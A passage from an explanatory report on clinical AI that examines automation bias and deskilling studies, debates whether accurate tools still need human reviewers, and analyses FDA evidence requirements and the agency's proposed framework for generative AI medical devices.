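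In an invented example of 2,000 patients, the tool alone gives the right diagnosis for 90% and the clinician alone for 75%. Their errors are independent, so the clinician is equally likely to be wrong whether the tool is right or wrong. When only the tool is right, the clinician accepts its advice 60% of the time. When only the clinician is right, they switch to the tool's wrong answer 30% of the time.

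| Who is right before the clinician sees the advice | Patients | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Only the tool | 450 | 270 |
| Only the clinician | 150 | 105 |
| Neither | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,725 |

Together, the clinician and the tool are right for 86% of patients, better than the clinician alone but worse than the tool alone. The clinician corrects 105 of the tool's errors and rejects 180 of its correct answers. Among the 200 patients for whom the tool is wrong, the clinician's accuracy falls from 75% to about 53%.

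Even a clinician who never followed a wrong suggestion would do worse than the tool, because they would correct 150 errors but still reject 180 correct answers. If they continued to follow 30% of the wrong suggestions, they would have to accept more than 77% of the correct ones to beat the tool.

### Wrong advice from language models

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports these rates for CORA, a language-model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after reading CORA's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to CORA's answer in 64% of the cases where only CORA was right, and kept their own answer in 65% of the cases where only they were right.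 The published counts can be broken down in the same way as the invented example.

| Who was right before the physician saw CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician | 48 | 31 |
| Neither | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

CORA alone was right in 87.5% of these decisions, so the physicians would have scored about five points higher by copying it every time. When CORA was wrong, their accuracy fell from 52% to 34%.

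Physicians and CORA also tended to get the same questions wrong, presumably because some questions are hard for everyone. Working alone, physicians were right 73% of the time when CORA was right and 52% of the time when it was wrong. Human review is therefore weakest in the cases that most need it. The estimate of how often physicians resisted wrong advice comes from only 48 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 78%. CORA used Llama-4 Scout, which is weaker than current models. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but physicians might not catch a larger share of them.

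*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were randomly assigned access to either ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations or a version with deliberate errors in three cases. Average scores for diagnostic reasoning were 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

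Those scores cover all six cases. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about twice as large as the drop across all six. But nobody in the trial worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

A doctor who agrees with a tool's wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses in some consultations and ran unseen in the others. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's leading diagnosis matched its suggestion in 56% of consultations with the display and 39% of those without it. The display therefore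 accounts for at most the 17-point difference, which could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The display also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one, from 62% to 75%. The company that makes the assistant was part of the research team.

The choice of denominator also changes how serious the problem looks. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged, with AI help, whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. Wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, which the paper reports as an automation bias rate of about 7%. Calculated the same way, the rate for CORA would be 17 in 736, or 2%, even though physicians gave up 35% of the correct answers that CORA contradicted. Correct advice in the pathology experiment fixed 29 wrong judgements, fewer than the 38 correct ones that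 wrong advice overturned. Time pressure did not make wrong advice overturn correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

### Earlier experiments, and how far they apply

Radiologists were vulnerable to wrong advice before language models arrived. *Augmentation or erosion* reviews a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten of these supplied ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the supplied rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

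The researchers had invented the ratings, and a tool in clinical use would be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The comparison also exaggerates the harm, because correct suggestions raised the higher figures. Still, the experiment shows that experience protects physicians only partly against the tool's mistakes.

An AI's failure to mark a cancer can also mislead readers. In another experiment covered by the same review, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The group of readers was small, and the researchers had chosen the cases to include many AI errors.

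Physicians also follow bad advice from people. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert. A hospital that replaced software with a colleague's opinion would still have this problem, though one colleague's mistake affects fewer patients than a flaw in widely used software.

Automation bias may be smaller in ordinary practice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies reporting the bias used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

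One real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that physicians had adopted a chatbot's assessments. Clinical notes by physicians who had the chatbot were nearly indistinguishable from notes by those who didn't. This suggests that physicians weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but the result would have been the same if they had ignored the chatbot.

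### Ignoring good advice

In the experiment with 50 physicians, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 hardly helped, although the model alone had a median score of 92% (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). They did not test why. *Augmentation or erosion* lists their possible explanations, including poor prompts and physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

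Radiologists can also give accurate software too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI had a higher AUROC than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's confidence was high. When the AI's confidence was low, its predictions made the radiologists perform worse.

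Staff are more likely to ignore a tool that gives false alarms, a problem known as alert fatigue. At Michigan Medicine, about seven in eight alerts from the first Epic sepsis model were false alarms.

A high override rate, meaning that clinicians dismiss most alerts, is hard to interpret. Suppose two wards each receive 100 alerts, 12 of them for patients who really have sepsis, and staff on both wards dismiss 85. On one ward, the 15 alerts they act on include 11 of the real cases. On the other, staff are too tired to read the alerts and pick 15 roughly at random, so they find about two. The override rate is 85% on both wards, and only checking what happened to the patients whose alerts were dismissed would reveal the difference.

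### Do doctors lose skill?

A clinician who relies on a tool may also become worse at working without it, and would then catch fewer of its errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the video as the doctor examines the bowel. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such software. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma (a polyp that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

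The confidence interval for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the comparison wasn't randomised, and *Augmentation or erosion* notes that seasons, other trends or a change in the patients could have contributed. For example, if doctors tended to use the AI mainly on patients who seemed likely to have polyps, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer polyps.

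In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) prospectively followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
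| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after the AI period than before it. The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software but did not clearly keep the gain.

This weakens the case for deskilling without refuting it. For the experienced doctors, the results are still compatible with a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The studies also measured different situations, since the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients and the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Training with AI might even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in later colonoscopies by doctors who had trained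 with it, but the study included only six endoscopists.

### Which remedies have evidence?

The usual proposal is to have the tool explain its advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points, and a ranked list of five diagnoses raised it by 2.5. Either of these two smaller gains could be due to chance.

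Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice give little support to their conclusion that reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors. When the model was wrong, radiologists gave its diagnosis in about 30% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 25–31% with the plain answer and 63–80% with the list. The step-by-step advice was also right more often than the plain answer, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this, but the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases where the format could matter most.

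Other experiments are less encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which advice from a systematically biased AI reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals below their baseline in another simulation, and explanations can sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. Many explanations of image software's predictions are produced after the prediction and may not reflect how the software reached it, as with a language model's account of itself.

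In the CORA study, how physicians judged the tool's citations was strongly associated with whether they kept their own answers. When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, physicians who thought none of its sources supported its answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in 8 of 23. The study did not randomise the citations, and physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Even so, citations can help physicians catch errors only if they can tell whether the sources support the answer.

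Showing the tool's uncertainty seems sensible, but Rajpurkar's finding that unsure predictions made radiologists worse suggests that it may be better to withhold them.

Evidence is mixed on whether clinicians should record their own judgement before consulting the AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US clinicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after working through written cases. Those who consulted it first scored 85% and those who consulted it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who consulted it first scored 8.9 points higher. Both groups scored above the 75% that clinicians achieved before seeing any AI output.

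The researchers planted no errors in the advice, and GPT-4 alone scored at least as high as the clinicians. The trial therefore measured the effect of delaying good advice, rather than how well an independent judgement protects against bad advice. In the CORA study, all the physicians recorded an answer first but still abandoned about a third of the correct answers that CORA contradicted. Everett and colleagues also noticed signs that the AI's supposedly independent analysis leaned towards the clinician's answer when it was given that answer with the case. Hospitals that want two independent opinions should hide the clinician's answer from the software too. Recording that answer also lets a hospital count how often the tool's advice leads a clinician to change a right answer to a wrong one.

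A second human reader could catch errors that the first misses. If each reader were right in 53% of the cases where the tool is wrong, and their errors were independent, at least one of the two would be right in about 78% of those cases. A second reader would help less if both had seen the same misleading advice, and someone would still have to decide which reader to believe when the two disagreed. MASAI kept a second reader for high-risk exams but did not test that reader's contribution separately.

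Rajpurkar proposes that the AI handle the cases in which it is confident and that clinicians take the rest, seeing its advice only if they are unsure. Suppose that the tool in the invented example is confident about 1,600 of the 2,000 patients and is right for 96% of them, but for only 66% of the other 400. If clinicians take those 400 and are right for 75%, the total is 1,836 correct diagnoses, or 92%. This is higher than the accuracy of the tool alone or with a clinician reviewing every case.

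The gain disappears if clinicians are right for fewer than 66% of the uncertain patients, which is possible because cases that are hard for software are often hard for people. The gain also requires the tool's confidence to be reliable, including for patients unlike those in its training data. Another reason for caution is a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which found that clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than teams in which the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

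Training has the least direct evidence. The physicians in Pakistan were misled despite 20 hours of training, but they might have done worse without it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another trial there, with 60 physicians. All of them had also been trained, so neither trial can show how much training helps.

### Should some tasks have no human reviewer?

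If clinicians make an accurate tool's results worse, one option is to stop asking them to review those results. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, made this argument in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. In the opening of their essay, posted by Khosla Ventures as *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they predict that AI alone will probably do better at cognitive tasks such as diagnosis and choosing treatments than physicians do, whether or not the physicians use AI. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical workflows, and maybe many, by 2030.

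*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on teams of people and AI, at least 20 of them medical. According to Medical Economics, pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone. The analysis covers studies published up to June 2023, before most research on language models in medicine. Models have improved greatly since then, so AI is probably now better than people at more tasks.

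Emanuel and his co-authors also cite a trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Adjusting insulin is a narrow task, and frequent blood sugar readings reveal mistakes, so it is a much better candidate for automation than diagnosing a new patient.

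The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases. *JAMA* readers might also weigh the Khoslas' financial interests. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health-care company, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI.

Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in health care, agrees that AI will often beat doctors when it receives a curated set of facts. But he objects that patients often don't know which facts matter, and that doctors do more than diagnose and choose treatments. He points to an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received the written version. In a reply published in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that the laypeople in that study were passing on someone else's symptoms. One of them reduced "the worst headache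 of their life" to a bad headache, which a real patient would be unlikely to do.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite a study of 461 real urgent-care visits as proof that AI can outperform a physician who has its advice, even when the facts of the case haven't been curated for it. In these visits, an AI interviewed patients by online chat before a physician saw them. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' final recommendations optimal in 67.1%.

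That conclusion is stronger than the study supports. Ba Srada and colleagues note that the researchers left out cases where the AI had low confidence, that reviewers could tell which recommendations came from the AI, and that it is unclear whether the physicians had seen its advice. The AI was better at spotting warning signs and following guidelines, while physicians were better at combining information and avoiding needless emergency referrals. The study is evidence that the AI gave good advice in high-confidence cases, which supports sending it those cases more than it supports removing physicians altogether.

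Most other comparisons between physicians and AI have the same weakness as retrospective tests, because someone has already collected the facts. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) concludes that these comparisons show AI's ability advancing rapidly but do not establish that it is safe or effective in real care. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than patient outcomes. These weaknesses limit the case for keeping a reviewer as much as the case for removing one, because the experiments in which physicians fell for planted errors also used written cases. A doctor at the bedside can notice that the patient looks far sicker than the software suggests.

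Some arguments for physician oversight do not depend on accuracy. John Whyte, who heads the AMA, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that physicians have to be in the loop because health care is delivered to people. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, arguing that clinicians must stay accountable for treatment decisions even where AI is better at diagnosis. Someone has to weigh a patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the outcome. This is a good reason for a physician to discuss treatment with the patient, but it does not require re-reading every image or recalculating every dose.

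An error count also treats all errors as equally harmful. In the invented example, removing the clinician would restore 180 correct diagnoses and lose 105 corrections, a net gain of 75. Whether that would make patients safer depends on how serious the cases in each group are. If the 180 were mostly minor rashes and the 105 included heart attacks, patients would be better off keeping the clinician, despite the lower accuracy.

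## What evidence do regulators require before and after a tool is sold?

In the United States, the evidence a company needs before it can sell a device depends mainly on whether a similar product is already on the market.

### Three US routes

The FDA sorts devices by risk into class I (low), class II (moderate) and class III (high). Software that counts as a device, and so doesn't qualify for the non-device CDS exemption, usually takes one of three routes to market.

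| Route | When a company uses it | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device, known as the predicate, is already on sale | The new device is substantially equivalent to the predicate |
| De Novo | No predicate exists, and the risk is low to moderate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, under controls the FDA sets for this new type of device |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | The device is in class III | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, normally from clinical studies |

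Nearly all medical AI has taken the 510(k) route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 AI devices on the FDA's list up to 2023, of which 668 had 510(k) clearance, 20 had De Novo authorization and three had premarket approval. IDx-DR, the retinal screening program, used De Novo because no similar device existed. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, other companies can use that device as a predicate.

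To be substantially equivalent, a new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the new device is at least as safe and effective. The reviewer therefore compares two products, and stored data is often enough for that comparison.

Suppose a cleared program marks possible lung nodules on CT scans and finds 90% of the nodules in an archive. A rival company can run its own program on a similar archive in which expert radiologists have already outlined the nodules. If the rival program finds about 90% with a similar number of false marks, it performs about as well. If the company also claims that the marks help radiologists, it can run a reader study in which 15 radiologists read 300 old scans with and without the marks. Both tests use existing scans, so the company doesn't have to recruit patients.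 Neither company has to show that finding the nodules helped anyone, because regulators accept the older product's value as given when they compare the two.

Any gap in the evidence for the older product, called the predicate, passes to the new one, which can then become the predicate for a third. Small losses of accuracy can also accumulate. If the first product found 90% of nodules and each successor were 2 percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, the fifth successor would find only 80%, yet a test on a few hundred images could easily miss the difference at each step. Newer software is usually better than what it replaces, so this decline is more a weakness in the rule than a description of what has happened.

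Most published test data are retrospective. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* covered 691 of the FDA's public summaries, of which 305 stated how the company had collected its data. In 252 of those 305, the data were entirely retrospective. Only six of the 691 summaries reported a randomised trial. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 68.6% of the devices it covered had a retrospective clinical analysis and 8.6% had a formal clinical trial. The other 22.8% had no reported clinical testing and relied on similarity to the predicate. Some of those were updates to a company's own cleared product, for which skipping a new clinical test is easier to defend.

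The strictest route doesn't guarantee evidence of benefit either. Mammography CAD, which showed no benefit in large American comparisons, had premarket approval.

On 7 January 2026, the FDA withdrew its general 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. It had advised companies to show that the output has a sound scientific link to the patient's condition, that the software computes it correctly, and that the result is clinically meaningful in the intended patients. The guidance was not binding, and the three regulatory routes have not changed, but companies no longer have a general account of what good evidence looks like.

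### 1,357 devices and three outcome trials

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much prospective evidence this system produces. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, they examined every AI device the FDA had authorised up to 5 December 2025.

| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
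| Trial results posted on the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Patient outcome as the trial's main endpoint | 3 | 0.2% |

The count of 34 trials is slightly too high, since the researchers classed four of them as retrospective. Of the 34, 28 had diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate as their main endpoint, 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer, and 32 had company sponsors.

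Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the linked trials. Of the other 298 devices, 31 (about one in ten) had a linked trial.

To find trials, the researchers collected registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages and looked them up on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry. They then searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for publications citing the same numbers. A separate automated search combined device names with words such as "mortality" and "readmission".

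This method can miss many studies. A summary written at clearance can't cite a trial registered two years later, and a hospital that tests a product independently may have no connection with the company's file. MASAI, the Swedish trial of Transpara, would be hard to find this way unless one of Transpara's summaries cited it. Even then, it might not count as an outcome trial, because the researchers excluded measures of diagnostic accuracy and might have treated MASAI's main endpoint, interval cancers, as one.

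Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed unregistered studies and companies' unpublished work. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so their figures can't show whether AI devices have less evidence than, say, new infusion pumps.

In an earlier count of 292 devices with validation data, researchers classed 148 as prospectively validated, 22 of them in randomised trials, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication. They defined "prospective" broadly, including any test on data collected after the study began. Still, 148 is more than four times the 34 in the later count, and it comes from a shorter list of devices, so 34 is best read as a minimum.

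The main conclusion still holds, though the exact figure of 0.2% is much less certain. Even if all 22 randomised trials had measured patient outcomes, which is unlikely, they would cover fewer than 8% of the devices with validation data.

### Does every device need an outcome trial?

Many of the 1,357 tools probably don't need a trial that counts deaths. If a program measures the volume of a heart chamber that a technician would otherwise trace by hand, and doctors already know how to use that measurement, it is enough to show that the program measures as well as the technician. Such a trial would take years and address a question no one has raised.

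An outcome trial matters more when the tool leads to decisions that nobody made before, such as treating patients who don't yet look ill. It also matters more when the benefit depends on how busy staff respond to the tool, or when the tool removes a person who might have caught its errors. Abulibdeh and colleagues didn't systematically record each device's autonomy or degree of physician oversight, so their data can't show which of the 1,323 devices without a linked trial most needed one.

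They propose three stages of evidence for all devices:

- **Before clearance:** retrospective validation on diverse data, with results by demographic group.
- **Around clearance:** a prospective study of at least 500 patients in ordinary care.
- **After clearance:** a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 patients and a patient outcome as its endpoint.

The first stage seems hard to object to. The last would require about 2.7 million participants if every current device had its own 2,000-patient trial, and trials of that size would be too small for many of the tools that most need testing. A trial with 1,000 patients in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality only if the rate drops from 10% to about 6.5%, and few alerts are likely to work that well. A single minimum size would be too large for the heart-measuring program and too small for a sepsis alarm.

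Abulibdeh and colleagues are more persuasive about incentives. Investors reward clearance, and insurers often pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that patients benefit, so a company gains little from a trial that might fail. Tying some payment to outcome evidence would give companies more reason to run trials, and it would not delay every product.

### The FDA's grid for generative AI

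Generative AI is harder to test than a program that reads one kind of image, because users can type almost anything and the same question can produce different answers. In a discussion paper dated 18 August 2026, the FDA considers how to regulate devices that use generative AI. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA leaves open whether its existing legal powers would cover the paper's ideas.

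Few products are affected so far. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics cites one clearance, for UpDoc in December 2025, but describes the product as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol.

The FDA starts with a grid that has two axes. One is how independently the software acts:

1. It gives information without directing anyone, as a cardiovascular risk score does.
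2. It directs an action, for example by urging a patient to seek emergency care.
3. It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts autonomously.

The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high, even though both are only information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Patient-facing tools may rank higher on the harm axis because patients are less able to check the output.

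AI Consult, the tool used in Nairobi, can direct a clinician to order a test or change a prescription. Because it covers all of primary care, the harm from a wrong answer ranges from trivial, when the patient has a cold, to severe, when a baby has a heart defect. The FDA would have to judge the tool by its most dangerous plausible use or judge each of its functions separately.

Doctronic's prescription renewals move along the first axis as Utah relaxes physician review. The system acts under supervision in Phase One and autonomously in Phase Three. Phase Two is harder to place because physicians review each renewal only after the system has issued it. The harm axis matters just as much, since wrongly renewing apixaban is far more dangerous than wrongly renewing vitamin E.

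The grid treats supervised action as less risky than autonomous action. This is reasonable only if supervisors catch errors, and the experiments on wrong advice suggest they often don't. A company could reduce its product's apparent risk by adding an approval button. The FDA could guard against this by asking for data on how many planted errors supervising clinicians catch.

### Testing a program like a doctor

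RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency describing its "competency-based approach" as inspired by how clinicians are evaluated and credentialed. The FDA reasons that licensing bodies test a doctor's knowledge and judgment on a sample of cases rather than on every patient the doctor might meet, require supervised practice, and continue to check performance afterwards.

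Benchmarking means running the finished product through large sets of test cases without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups, and the FDA would choose among them based on the product's purpose and risk.

| Group | What testers would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies without sending everyone to hospital; staying within the intended use when a user tries to manipulate the program; expressing uncertainty and deferring to a clinician when appropriate |
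| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge of current guidelines; gathering the relevant facts; calculating doses; communicating clearly |
| Generalisability | Consistent answers when a question is repeated or reworded; performance across demographic groups, dialects and levels of literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Planning within safe limits; noticing errors in other software it uses; stopping for human approval before an irreversible step |

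The company would have to set its pass marks in advance and test the product as users will receive it, rather than the underlying language model. The people grading the answers should be independent of both the company and the model's developer. The FDA is open to another language model doing the grading if it meets the same standard of independence.

Passing the equivalent of a medical exam should count for less in software than in a person. An exam works for people partly because someone who can answer 200 questions about medicine has usually learned to examine a patient too. A language model may have seen the questions during training, a problem the FDA raises about public benchmarks. One doctor's mistaken belief about a drug can harm only that doctor's patients, while a popular program could repeat the same mistake in thousands of clinics on the same day.

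### Five steps of clinical confirmation

Because benchmarks may not predict how a product performs in real use, the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. Innolitics describes five approaches to this, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure.

| Approach | What happens | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The product answers real questions or cases from the past | How it handles current patients, and what users do with its answers |
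| Shadow deployment (a silent trial) | It runs on live cases, but nobody uses its output in care | How clinicians or patients respond |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients and talk to it | Whether real patients describe their symptoms as clearly |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its output on real cases, sometimes without knowing where the output came from | Whether better-rated advice leads to better health |
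| Prospective study | Researchers follow its use in care, sometimes in a randomised trial | Depends on the design and the outcome measured |

A company wouldn't have to complete all five. The FDA writes that clinical confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case", and the product's position on the grid would influence how much the company has to do.

Testing with standardised patients fills a gap in the evidence because it checks whether a program asks for the facts it needs. Only a prospective study with a fair comparison can show that patients do better.

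The FDA also asks what standard a product should have to match when a question has no single right answer. Options include the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". About half of clinicians are better than the median, so a program that only matches it could give a good specialist advice that is worse than their own judgment. The same program might be a large improvement for a patient who would otherwise see nobody. Digital Health Insights adds that it is unclear how such a standard would fit with legal responsibility for harm.

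### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks if the company monitors the product more closely after launch. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and checking whether performance drifts.

US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. This works well for a pump that breaks but poorly for decision support. When a program fails to suggest cancer, the patient is diagnosed late. Because late diagnoses also happen without software, nobody may think to report it. Recalls still reveal some problems. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a study of 950 AI devices in which 6% were recalled, nearly half of them within a year of clearance.

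Innolitics strongly favours accepting less premarket evidence in exchange for continuous monitoring after sale. It argues that a premarket study captures one version of the software in one group of patients, months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. Continuous monitoring can catch later failures, including those that arise when an outside supplier changes the underlying language model. Innolitics has an interest in the outcome because it sells regulatory and engineering services to such companies, but its argument about changing models is sound.

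Accepting less premarket evidence in exchange for monitoring after sale suits some risks better than others. Suppose one output in 500 is dangerous. A premarket study of 500 patients, with one output each, has a 37% chance of containing no dangerous output, so small premarket studies are a poor safeguard against rare errors. Suppose the product then goes on sale and produces 10,000 outputs a month, of which clinicians review 200. On average, they will take two and a half months to reach the first dangerous one. By then the product will have produced about 50, so monitoring finds the problem only after patients have been exposed to it.

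Monitoring also can't easily show whether the product helps. All three of the FDA's methods measure the quality of the output, but an alert can stay accurate for years while doctors ignore it. Showing benefit would require a comparison group, which is harder to arrange once every hospital has bought the product. CAD was already used in most American breast screening when the largest comparison found no benefit.

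A fairer version of the trade would limit the first launch to some hospitals, randomise the order in which they receive the product, and set a deadline for the company to report results. The FDA would also need to decide in advance what result would end sales. Otherwise, uncertainty that the FDA accepted as temporary could remain for as long as the product is sold.

Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA may need new legal powers to enforce some kinds of monitoring. The agency's guidance already allows data collected after a tool is sold to resolve some questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data.

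### Responses to the FDA's proposals

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Robeznieks reports in *FDA must guard against bias in AI, focus on patient outcomes* that the association had gone further in its response to an earlier FDA paper on machine learning, asking for a focus on patient outcomes as a "foundational requirement".

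*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This argument is convincing for the model itself, but developers usually need the hospital's help with monitoring because the hospital has the records of patients' outcomes.

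Industry accepts the general idea of the grid but worries about how its categories are drawn. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could place the same product differently. The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of reducing risk. It wants the grid to guide how much evidence a company collects, not to become a new classification system.

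The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general ability that software doesn't have. It wants tests of the specific tasks a product is meant to perform. The two positions may be closer than they sound, since the FDA already proposes to choose benchmarks by intended use. The Chamber is more persuasive when it argues that patient-facing tools shouldn't automatically count as riskier. A program that prepares questions for a patient's next appointment is safer than one that tells the patient to change a dose tonight. The grid's first axis already accounts for much of that difference.

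Legal critics find the paper incomplete. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to classes I, II and III. Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for verification and validation, which device makers already carry out. She also argues that the paper omits a first step, because a company derives its pass marks from a specification of what the product should do, and the FDA doesn't explain how to write one for software whose outputs vary.

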